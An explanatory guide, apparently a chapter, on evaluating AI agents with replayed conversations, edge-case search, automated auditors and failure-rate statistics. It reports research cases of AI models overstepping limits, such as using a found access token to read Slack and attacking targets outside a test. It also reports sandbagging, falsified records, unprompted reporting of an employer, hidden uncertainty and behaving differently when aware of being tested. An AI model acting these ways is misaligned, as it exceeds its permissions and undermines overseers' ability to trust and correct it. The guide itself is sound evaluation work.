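OpenAI now makes this check routinely. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it reports a median error of 1.5 from replaying GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. To forecast changes, it compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out. But it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its replay software. A team that wants to check its forecasts therefore has to keep both the forecasts and the software that produced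 them.

### Replaying an agent's work

Testers can replay a chat reply with little more than the conversation. An agent also depends on files and records, so testers have to restore these to their state at the point where they cut the conversation. In the kettle example, the order must exist and the refunds table must still be empty.

The restored environment can match the original in some respects and differ in others. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines recorded failures in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. It distinguishes four things a replay can match: the printed output, the database changes, the grader's verdict, and the hidden state that a later step needs. Two ways of reconstructing the runs differed greatly when the text had to match exactly, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared database changes and verdicts.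 The shop should therefore compare the tables before it rejects a replay over a different time stamp. The replay may still differ from the original when the tables match, since they may not show an expired login.

If the agent only reads records, the testers may not need to restore anything. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mode that gives a new model the exact tool results the old one received and compares their observations, inferences and final verdicts. This would suit an agent that investigates suspicious refund claims for staff, but it suits the refund agent less well because the new model may call a tool that the old one never used.

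OpenAI has replayed its employees' coding work, with another model emulating the tools. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay indicated that serious misbehaviour would become more common than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's actual use inside the company. This is encouraging evidence that replay can work for agents as well as chat, although the system card gives no error figure for that comparison.

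OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger replay of 54,218 coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task from the same point. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Both models faced identical tasks, so a different mix of work can't explain the gap. Such a comparison needs a lot of data because flags are rare, occurring in only 0.06 percent of Astra's runs. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

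### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's conversations, and a new company may have none of its own. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to have their conversations published with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They ranked two models correctly in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The public data are therefore useful for a rough estimate but weak for choosing between two similar models.

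In a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. The WildChat conversations predate GPT-5.1 by more than a year, but replaying them still brought out the model's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its live rate.

Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that the researchers associate with agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is complete, than in the other categories. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.44 average, because it covers more models and uses raw ratios, which become enormous when a forecast is close to zero. It is still a serious warning for the shop, because a false refund report belongs to these categories and few WildChat users asked a model to do anything beyond answering them.

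Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from the audit tool Petri. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

Such close agreement is strange because Petri tests for deception and attempts to escape oversight in long, invented scenarios, while about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a greeting. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Both measures also followed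 a similar trend over time, so the models' ages may account for part of the agreement.

A company that used WildChat to choose a safer model would get a ranking much like Petri's, but this similarity is not evidence that a few thousand short chats can replace a search for rare and serious misconduct.

### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the results will overstate how carefully it behaves in deployment.

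Williams and colleagues gave traces from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked them whether each trace came from ordinary use or a test. They also used a monitor to find traces in which the original model had reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it.

| Source of the traces | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
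| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding jobs | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 1.5% |

In each of the conventional tests, the model recognised between 98.9 and 100 percent of traces as tests. Many were easy to recognise because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

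The last column shows that a model can recognise a test when asked and still not think about it while working. AIME looks like an exam to almost anyone, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about the grading. Awareness of being tested probably matters less on AIME than in a test of honesty, where the model could change its answer to please the grader.

Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the older model o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that these remarks had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the amount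 of bias changed. They take this as evidence that the models had not already silently assumed they were being evaluated, since the sentence would then have added no new information.

The effect does not always make a model look better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at a late stage of training with the released version. In a test that gave the model a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of runs, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a test that pressured the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. They could not tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading or oversight.

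A model may also misbehave because it believes its environment is simulated. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs where they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure that it was in one, the test overstates the danger. AISI does not yet know whether that was the case, and notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they did damage.

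Replay reduces evaluation awareness but may not remove it for newer agents. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. The comparison is imperfect because several models produced the original work. The emulated tools may also have raised the rates, since a judge mistook Astra's replayed run for the real one in only 42.6 percent of comparisons.

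Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. This suggests that voiced awareness did not produce the improvement. Astra may still have recognized tests without saying so in its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor did.

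Some outside testers now discount good results for this reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of another frontier model's alignment because the model's output expressed this awareness so often.

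The danger is milder for a refund agent, since a model has little reason to act differently in a test when the task is refunding a kettle. The shop can still look for obvious clues by mixing real and invented traces and asking a model to sort them and explain its choices. One clue may be the ".example" email addresses used to protect real people. The testers could replace these with more natural addresses at a domain the shop owns, which would keep that protection, and they should block outgoing mail anyway.

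### What past conversations cannot show

Replay is of little help in testing a new ability, just as it is with a new product. If the old agent could not exchange goods, most customers will have stopped asking it to, so the recordings will contain few requests for exchanges.

Replay also has to stop when the customer would need to answer the candidate. If the candidate asks for a photo of the crack instead of checking the order, the recorded customer's next message no longer fits. Williams and colleagues generated only one reply per conversation, and found no meaningful improvement in early trials with more. One reply may be enough to measure how often a chatbot says something harmful, but a refund can take several exchanges, and one good step doesn't prove that the customer gets the $38. The testers could have a user simulator continue the conversation, but that would bring back the simulator's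 excessive patience and politeness.

The candidate also inherits the old agent's work. If the old agent had already confirmed who owned the order, the replay doesn't show whether the candidate would have checked. If the old agent had made a false promise, the candidate has to deal with a problem it might never have caused. The shop should therefore include plenty of first messages in its sample and report their results separately.

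Rare failures will usually be missing from a sample of real data. OpenAI does not expect its replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random sample of a million.

People's requests change too. Customers will complain about unwanted presents in January, and they may try more ambitious requests once they notice that an agent has improved. OpenAI's data suggest that the most recent conversations make the best openings for tests, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next.

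### Consent and anonymisation

A company that stores users' conversations isn't necessarily allowed to use them for testing. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it to improve its models with their data. It left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only totals and statistical comparisons.

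Such filters change what a test covers. OpenAI also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons, and warns that its rates best represent the conversations that remained. If the shop did the same, its test would leave out every conversation in which a customer sent a photo of a broken kettle, and with it many damage claims. The shop should count how many conversations each filter removes and write synthetic tasks to fill the largest gaps.

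Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. People who wrote to a shop about a late parcel may not expect their messages to reach a model supplier as test material. Consent is one of several possible legal bases, so the shop needs legal advice before it copies any data. It also needs a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data.

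Replacing names with codes does not make the records anonymous if the shop can still match the codes to the names. Free text is even harder to anonymize, because a customer who writes that the kettle was for her mother's ninetieth birthday at a named care home may be identifiable even after her name and address are removed.

Anonymisation can also break the test. If a program replaces every order number with the same placeholder, the agent can't look anything up, and the placeholder is a sign to the model that somebody has edited the conversation. The replacement has to be consistent, so that order 5127 becomes the same invented number in the message, the database and the payment log. The program should move all the dates in a case by the same number of days, or a valid claim may fall outside the 30-day limit.

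Even careful cleaning removes some of the irregularities that make real data useful for testing. A customer may misspell her surname, use two email addresses and give her husband's name for the delivery. If a program replaces these details with a consistent invented identity, a difficult identity check becomes an easy one. Testers should note such irregularities before cleaning and recreate them with invented details. They can then rerun the current agent on the cleaned and uncleaned versions of some conversations, inside systems approved for personal data, to see whether cleaning changed its success rate.

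### Choosing between synthetic and real data

Real and simulated data work best together when testers hold back some of the real conversations. For Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues split 8,000 real conversations in half, using one half to set up their simulators and the other to check the results. If they had used the same conversations for both, a simulator that merely copied its examples would have looked accurate.

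| Testing question | Data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent refuse a claim 45 days after delivery? | Synthetic | The testers can set the date and know the right answer |
| Can it handle a product that the shop has not sold before? | Synthetic | No past conversations exist |
| Does it pay twice if a refund goes through but the tool reports an error? | Synthetic | The fault may be too rare to appear in a sample |
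| How often will it falsely report a refund in ordinary use? | Real | The answer depends on the usual mix of requests |
| Will a new version do this more often than the current one? | Real | Both versions can continue the same openings |
| Does the sandbox behave like the live system? | Real | The current agent's replayed and live failure rates should match |
| Will customers who forget their order number still get a refund? | Both | Recordings show how people ask, but somebody has to answer the agent's new questions |
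| Can the simulator rank two versions correctly? | Both | Only real conversations can confirm its ranking |
| Does the agent behave differently when it notices a test? | Both | The same request can appear in an invented conversation and a replayed one |

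## Finding edge cases

Edge cases are unusual situations in which an agent may fail even though it handles common ones. A random sample of past conversations contains few of them, so testers have to look for them deliberately. Edge cases come from four sources.

| Source | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Rare input | A woman asks for a refund on a kettle that her late father ordered from his own account |
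| Rare system state | The payment service has paid the $38, but its confirmation never arrived |
| Rare combination | A customer who paid half by gift card claims exactly $100 on the thirtieth day |
| Rare behaviour on an ordinary input | A customer reports a cracked kettle, and in one trial out of 500 the agent refunds the toaster on the same order |

The request in the toaster example is ordinary, so inventing stranger requests won't expose the fault. Testers can find it only by running ordinary tasks many times or reading a large number of traces. A more selective search is more useful for the other three kinds of edge case.

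### Covering every pair of conditions

To search for rare combinations, testers list the conditions that vary between requests and a few values for each. With five conditions and three values each, the shop would need 3⁵ = 243 tests to try every combination. But many faults depend on only two conditions, and far fewer tests can cover every pair of values.

There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions, and each choice has nine pairs of values, which makes 90 pairs. A single test covers ten of them because it sets all five conditions at once. These 11 tests cover all 90:

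| Test | Claim | Days since delivery | Paid by | Customer first gives | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | 6 | Card | Order number | Works |
| 2 | $100 | 30 | Card | Email address | Pays, then reports an error |
| 3 | $140 | 30 | Gift card | Order number | Fails once |
| 4 | $100 | 45 | Gift card | Email address | Works |
| 5 | $38 | 30 | Half each | Email address | Fails once |
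| 6 | $100 | 6 | Gift card | Wrong number | Fails once |
| 7 | $140 | 45 | Card | Wrong number | Fails once |
| 8 | $100 | 45 | Half each | Order number | Pays, then reports an error |
| 9 | $140 | 30 | Half each | Wrong number | Works |
| 10 | $38 | 45 | Gift card | Wrong number | Pays, then reports an error |
| 11 | $140 | 6 | Half each | Email address | Pays, then reports an error |

Engineers call such a set a covering array of strength two. Free programs such as PICT and ACTS can generate one. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists both programs.

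Only tests 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the table should reach the payment tool, because the agent should pay nothing on a $140 claim or on a claim made after 45 days. Test 10 is the only one that pairs a gift card with a payment that goes through but reports an error, and the agent should not make a payment in that test, so the pair goes untested. The shop should test refusals and handovers separately and build its pairs from values that lead to a payment. Two amounts, two dates and three values for each of the other conditions make 108 combinations, and nine tests can cover every pair of values.

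Covering every pair of values still leaves most combinations of three values untested, because 11 tests can include at most 110 of the 270. The method also can't cover a condition that nobody thought to list.

### Varying a case the agent has passed

Testers can also take a task that the agent passes and change it in ways that should not affect the outcome. The kettle customer might write "last Tuesday" instead of a date, mention the crack before the product, or add that the toaster is fine. The correct outcome is still one refund of $38, so testers don't have to work out a new one. This is called **metamorphic testing**, which *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to agents.

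*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, warns that a misspelling or paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. If "cracked" becomes "marked", for example, the agent may be right to ask for a photo. Someone should therefore read a sample of the variations. The testers should also run both versions several times, because identical runs can end differently.

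*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) varies the customer's behaviour instead of the wording. Yang, Xu and colleagues write a clean conversation for each task, then rewrite it so that the customer gives too little information, gives too much, invents details, changes goal, contradicts earlier requirements or becomes hostile. They use a model to reject any version in which the agent could no longer work out what it needs. All 19 models they tested completed less than 40 percent of the tasks, and nearly all did noticeably worse with difficult customers.

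GPT-5.4 sorted 1,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and put 22.6 percent in one of the six categories of difficult user behaviour, most often because the user had given too little information. People with a broken kettle may behave differently from people trying out a free chatbot, so the shop should count these behaviours in its own conversations before deciding how many tests to give each one.

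### Breaking the tools at chosen moments

Injecting tool faults can put a system into rare states, but the choice of fault matters. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, 90 percent of the injected faults were time-outs, server errors, rate limits and lost connections, and the rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies. None was a complete, plausible reply containing a wrong value, a fault that agents are particularly bad at noticing.

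*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice faulty tool results, using six models on 24 tasks. Each faulty trial contained one fault, after which the tools worked normally. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when the tool returned a believable wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials without an injected fault, partly because the tools produced some real errors. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so the strongest current agents may do better, but the shop should still include a few wrong prices and dates among its faults.

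A lost confirmation needs its own tests because it can lead to a double refund. The testers interrupt the same refund before the payment, after the payment but before the reply, and after the reply. Xu (2026) ran trials of this kind in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using recorded model responses. When the reply was lost or late after an action succeeded, software without safeguards repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A version that gave every action a unique key, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, repeated the action in none.

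Preventing a duplicate does not show whether the first attempt worked. Xu kept the keys but removed the step that checks the receiving system after a crash. No action happened twice, but all 100 crashes that came just after an action left its result uncertain. For the shop, a trial should pass only if the customer has exactly one refund and the agent has confirmed that it exists.

### Generating cases from the rules: EDGEGEN

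A language model can write hard cases, but if testers simply ask for some, it tends to produce obvious ones or to invent orders that don't exist. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, start from the agent's written policy instead. They work at SAP, a business software company, and published the method in September. It has five steps:

1. Work out which tools can follow one another, and choose a sequence that the policy allows.
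2. Extract the policy's rules, keep the five most important, and list every subset of them. Five rules give 32 subsets, including the empty one, and a model removes any whose rules can't apply together.
3. Search the database for records that fit the chosen rules and tools.
4. Write the customer's request and the requirements for a correct response.
5. Check that the records exist and that the agent could respond correctly with its tools. If not, start again.

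In one retail case, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie, but the shop only exchanges items for another version of the same product. The agent has to verify the customer's identity and then refuse. In an airline case, the customer says a flight has already left or been disrupted, while the database lists it as available. The agent has to look up the flight before it offers anything.

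For the refund agent, a subset might combine the 30-day limit with the ownership rule. EDGEGEN would look for an order delivered 45 days ago and write a request from someone who didn't place it but claims it arrived last week.

The researchers mostly used their cases to improve agents. They generated 15 tasks each for the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and for ToolSandbox, a set of phone-management tasks. GPT-5.4 attempted every task eight times, and they trained six small and medium-sized open models on its successful runs. They then tested the models on 10 to 15 human-written tasks per benchmark and measured progress, the share of a task's requirements that the agent met.

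Average progress rose in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On the airline tasks, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had the largest relative gain, from 0.26 to 0.37, while Qwen3.5-35B rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. When the researchers left the models unchanged and used the cases to rewrite the agent's instructions and tools, an agent based on Gemma 4 rose from 0.43 to 0.56, compared with 0.51 using human-written cases. For GPT-5.4, the human-written cases worked slightly better (0.83 versus 0.80).

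The rewritten instructions help explain the gain for Gemma. In most of the human-written cases, the agent had to carry out a valid request, and these cases led to a long list of specific rules. EDGEGEN's cases included false claims and requests the agent had to refuse, and they led to a short routine of looking up the facts, checking the policy, confirming with the customer and then acting.

These results show that the cases make good training material for weaker agents. They are less informative about testing, because the researchers did not count how many distinct faults the cases exposed. Some of the cases were also faulty. People read ten airline runs and ten ToolSandbox runs that had received full marks, and confirmed only six of the airline runs and four of the ToolSandbox runs. The others had loose requirements, missing details or mistakes by the model grader. One extracted rule said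 that customers may not exceed their free baggage allowance, although the policy lets them pay $50 for each extra bag. A test based on that rule would fail an agent for following the policy, so someone who knows the shop's refund policy should approve the extracted rules before the shop generates any cases.

### How an automated auditor works

Unlike EDGEGEN, which fixes each request before the trial starts, an automated auditor changes its approach during the trial. The best-known example is Petri, whose invented tool replies often look unrealistic to the models under test. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

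Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes three roles, each played by a language model. The **auditor** runs the scenario, the **target** is the model under test, and the **judge** scores the finished transcript. An audit proceeds as follows:

1. A tester writes a seed, a short description of what to investigate. The shop's seed might be: "Play a customer whose claim is two weeks too late, and try to get a refund anyway."
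2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's instructions, declares some tools and sends the first message.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. The auditor reads this and writes the next message or the tool's result.
4. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. The target remembers nothing of the abandoned attempt, but the auditor does.
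5. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each kind of behaviour, such as deception, and cites the messages that justify each score.

Rolling a conversation back to an earlier point is an efficient way to find a weakness. If the agent refuses a blunt demand for a refund, the auditor can return to the same point and mention a stay in hospital instead. But a refund on the sixth attempt proves only that some approach works, and is little evidence of how many customers would find it. The judge also scores the audit itself, including how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor carried it out properly, and testers should read those scores first.

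The auditor normally invents the tools' replies, so the shop would do better to connect it to the existing sandbox, where a real database records each refund. Anthropic has taken a similar approach with an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software it has in actual use.

### Following near-failures

An adaptive search uses the results of one round of tests to choose the next. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) starts with 20 random combinations of features, such as the topic of a request, its politeness and its spelling mistakes. A language model turns each combination into a message, the system under test answers, and each answer gets a quality score between 0 and 1. The search keeps the combinations with the worst scores, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tests the new combinations. It repeats this until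 the time runs out.

The search needs a graded score because pass or fail alone doesn't show which cases are closer to failure. The refund agent could score 0 for a wrong payment, 0.3 for an attempted payment that the tool blocked, 0.6 for a correct refusal after first promising a refund, and 1 for a clean refusal. The search would start from the blocked attempt and try other amounts, dates and excuses until a payment went through.

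BMW engineers and academic researchers tested adaptive search on six language models, using harmful requests, and on two assistants that recommend places to drivers, one of them BMW's own. Given the same amount of time, adaptive search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, which included random search and a set of tests covering combinations of four features.

### Counting distinct failures

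A search will keep returning to a weakness it has found, so many failures may come from only a few different faults. Sorokin and colleagues therefore pooled the failures from every method, grouped similar ones, and measured what share of the groups each method had found.

| System under test | Adaptive search | Combinations of four | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, harmful requests | 79% | 88% | 89% |
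| GPT-5-chat, harmful requests | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Assistant using public data, GPT-5-chat | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| BMW's assistant, GPT-5-chat | 99% | 95% | 96% |

By this measure, the large advantage of adaptive search nearly disappears, and on DeepSeek-V3 it becomes a disadvantage, because that model failed so often that random search did well. Adaptive search seems more worthwhile for a strong agent that rarely fails. The percentages also overstate how complete each search was, since the groups contain only failures that at least one method found.

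*ProbeLLM* (2026) reports another sign that searches eventually stop finding new failures. Searching more deeply raised the failure rate on four of five datasets but lowered it slightly on the fifth, probably because the additional cases repeated earlier ones.

Grouping failures by similar text can still mislead. Two failed refund conversations may look alike but have different causes, while a double payment and a wrong order may both happen because the agent didn't read the tool's reply. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a failure as new only if preventing it takes a new rule. They turn the failures in an existing set of tests into short rules, such as "You must confirm the recipient when a search returns several matches." They then add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the newly generated cases. Any cases that still fail once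 all the rules are added are failures the existing tests had missed.

A model generated the cases by listing sequences of tool calls and what could go wrong at each step. For example, the agent might pick the wrong record during a search, act on outdated information, or fail to check that an action worked. Across three published safety benchmarks, the agent still acted unsafely in more than 20 percent of the generated cases after it had received every rule. That figure probably overstates the gaps in the rules, because the main experiments used weak models such as GPT-4o-mini, which may break rules they have been given. The shop can still use the idea. If one sentence in the agent's instructions fixes 40 failures, the shop should count them as one discovery.

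Testers who already have a large suite must also decide which tests to run first. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) used a language model to estimate the difficulty of each programming task. When only a fifth of the tasks could be run, choosing those rated hardest exposed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for a random choice. This method is useful for a quick check after a change, but the result does not show whether the extra failures had different causes.

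No single method covers all four kinds of edge case. A shop with a week for testing could start with the pairs and the tool faults, which take little work and are easy to repeat, and then generate cases from the policy. It could save adaptive search and automated auditors for rules where a single failure would be expensive, such as the $100 limit.

### Auditing traces in bulk

All these searches need some idea of what to vary or provoke. Testers can also find rare behaviour by running the agent on thousands of ordinary requests and having a model read every trace without a list of faults to look for. Sheahan and Carroll asked their judge for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply contained anything misaligned, a short reason, and a description of the problem. Testers can then group the descriptions and read some examples from each group. OpenAI also found calculator hacking this way in its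 replay.

A shop that buys its model from a supplier usually can't see the model's full reasoning, which makes some faults harder to recognise. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their judge, the average error in their forecasts of misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model has doubts and doesn't mention them. For instance, the shop may not be able to tell from its traces that the agent was guessing which order the customer meant.

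### Judging a find

If a search produces a trial in which the agent refunds a kettle twice, the testers should find out what the result means before anyone rewrites the agent.

To reproduce an edge case, testers restore the same starting state and run the case perhaps 20 times. They need repeated runs because, even without a fault, two runs of the same task in Kraishan's experiments ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. The harness should inject any fault at the same point in each run. The program in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does this by following a repeatable schedule.

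The testers then remove one detail at a time to learn which ones matter. Anthropic did this after models in Petri tests told outsiders about supposed wrongdoing by a fictional employer. The models did so less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was only putting sugar in sweets.

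The testers check whether each edge case could really happen. They ask the people who run the payment service whether it can make a payment and then report an error, and search the service's logs for examples. The shop's database may prevent a customer from having two accounts with one email address. If so, the testers can drop that case or keep it as a low priority.

A failure may come from the sandbox rather than the agent, so testers need to rule that out. For example, the mocked payment tool may have recorded one refund twice, or the grader may have counted a reversed payment. False failures are common when models write the tests. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) examined failures from two programs that used Claude Opus 5 to write tests for ordinary software. Of 30 failures sampled from each program, only 9 were real faults for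 one and 4 for the other. EDGEGEN's failures were more reliable, with people attributing 10 of 15 to the agent in the airline tasks and 9 of 12 in ToolSandbox.

Testers also have to ask what the agent could have known. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, two runs with the same fault and the same result may differ in the information available to the agent. If the order search wrongly gives the kettle's price as $58 and nothing else in the sandbox shows $38, no agent could have paid the right amount. If the agent also opened a receipt for $38, it should have noticed the conflict.

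**Estimate frequency and harm.** A search picks unusual cases on purpose, so its failure rate is not the rate that customers will experience. The testers can instead calculate

expected failures per day = requests per day × share with the condition × failure rate under the condition

If one in 2,000 logged requests leads to a payment with a lost confirmation, this happens about five times in the shop's 10,000 daily requests. If the agent pays twice in 8 of 20 trials of this case, the shop can expect about two double refunds a day and a loss of about $76 if each is for a kettle. A fault that shows one customer another's home address might deserve attention first even if it occurs only once a month.

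The testers add the failure to the test suite by saving the simplest version that still fails, along with a similar case in which the agent should pay. Without the second case, an agent that refuses every claim after a payment error would seem to be fixed. The testers should also withhold a few variations from whoever writes the fix, to check that it works beyond the original example.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) presents a tool for confirming fixes. It records the replies of real tools, reruns the agent with one reply altered, and repeats the same fault after the developer has made a change. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the success rate after time-outs from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent. With outdated data, the same agent still succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten whichever fix Mazumder tried, presumably because it had no way to tell that the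 data was old.

### Whether generated cases are realistic

Critics say that generated tests can be so contrived that they waste developers' time, or too conventional because they include only difficulties that a model can generate. If the generator, agent and grader belong to the same model family, they may all make the same error about a refund policy, and no test will reveal it. Anthropic accepts that using current models as auditors fundamentally limits what Petri, its automated auditing tool, can find.

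EDGEGEN provides some evidence of the second problem. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini was tuned on 10, 30 and then 60 generated tasks, and its results on other generated tasks improved each time. On tasks written by people, its average progress was 0.51 without tuning, and 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46 after tuning on 10, 30 and 60 tasks. The agent was getting better at the hard cases EDGEGEN generates, which differ somewhat from the ones people write.

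Making a test case more realistic can also make the opportunity for misconduct harder to notice, so a model may behave well only because it missed that opportunity. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a separate model checks each of the auditor's steps and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. Together with better seeds, this reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 percent. However, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for misconduct had become less obvious. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed them.

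A contrived case can still expose a real weakness. Some models tried to report a sweet factory for using sugar. That scenario is unrealistic, but their response suggests that they were reacting to how the story was set up and not to any harm. The weakness matters more if the same fault appears when testers replace the odd details with ordinary ones.

The usual answer to both criticisms is to start from real incidents, which Anthropic recommends as one of the best sources of seed ideas. The shop could take a complaint about a double refund, remove the customer's details, and have a model vary the product, the amount and when the payment service failed. The original incident makes the variations more plausible, and it may involve something no model would have suggested, such as a courier who marks parcels as delivered a day early. Real incidents also leave out some failures, because the shop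 knows only about those that somebody noticed, and customers seldom report an extra refund.

Testers can also use past incidents to measure what the generator misses. They could set aside 20 old complaints, generate cases from the policy alone, and count how many of the 20 problems appear in those cases. If 15 do, the other five show which kinds of case people still need to write themselves.

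## How many runs are enough

An edge case shows that a failure can happen, but before release the shop also needs to know how often failures will happen. Most of its test runs will end without a failure. How much a set of failure-free runs proves depends on how many there are, how much they vary, and how closely they resemble real traffic.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of requests, and the testers run n independent trials on requests picked at random from ordinary traffic. The chance that every trial passes is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95 percent upper bound, the testers find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

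(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad refunds a day, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 50 clean runs, the true rate may be zero, but the shop cannot rule out a rate of 5 percent, so the bound is not an estimate of the true rate. Testers can also use the rule to work out how rare a failure they can expect to catch. Sheahan and Carroll note that with 100,000 replies, they had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of any misbehaviour that occurs in about 0.003 percent of replies.

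Drug researchers have long used the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 150 of the shop's 3,000 clean runs involved a gift card, the bound for gift-card refunds is 3/150, or 2 percent, even though the bound for all runs is 0.1 percent.

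*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader of a "zero events" result should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The model grader in the earlier calibration example passed six of ten bad conversations, so it would catch 40 percent of failures. With that grader, the bound becomes 3/(0.4n), and 3,000 clean runs are compatible with up to 25 bad conversations a day instead of ten.

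### RAND's calculation for self-driving cars

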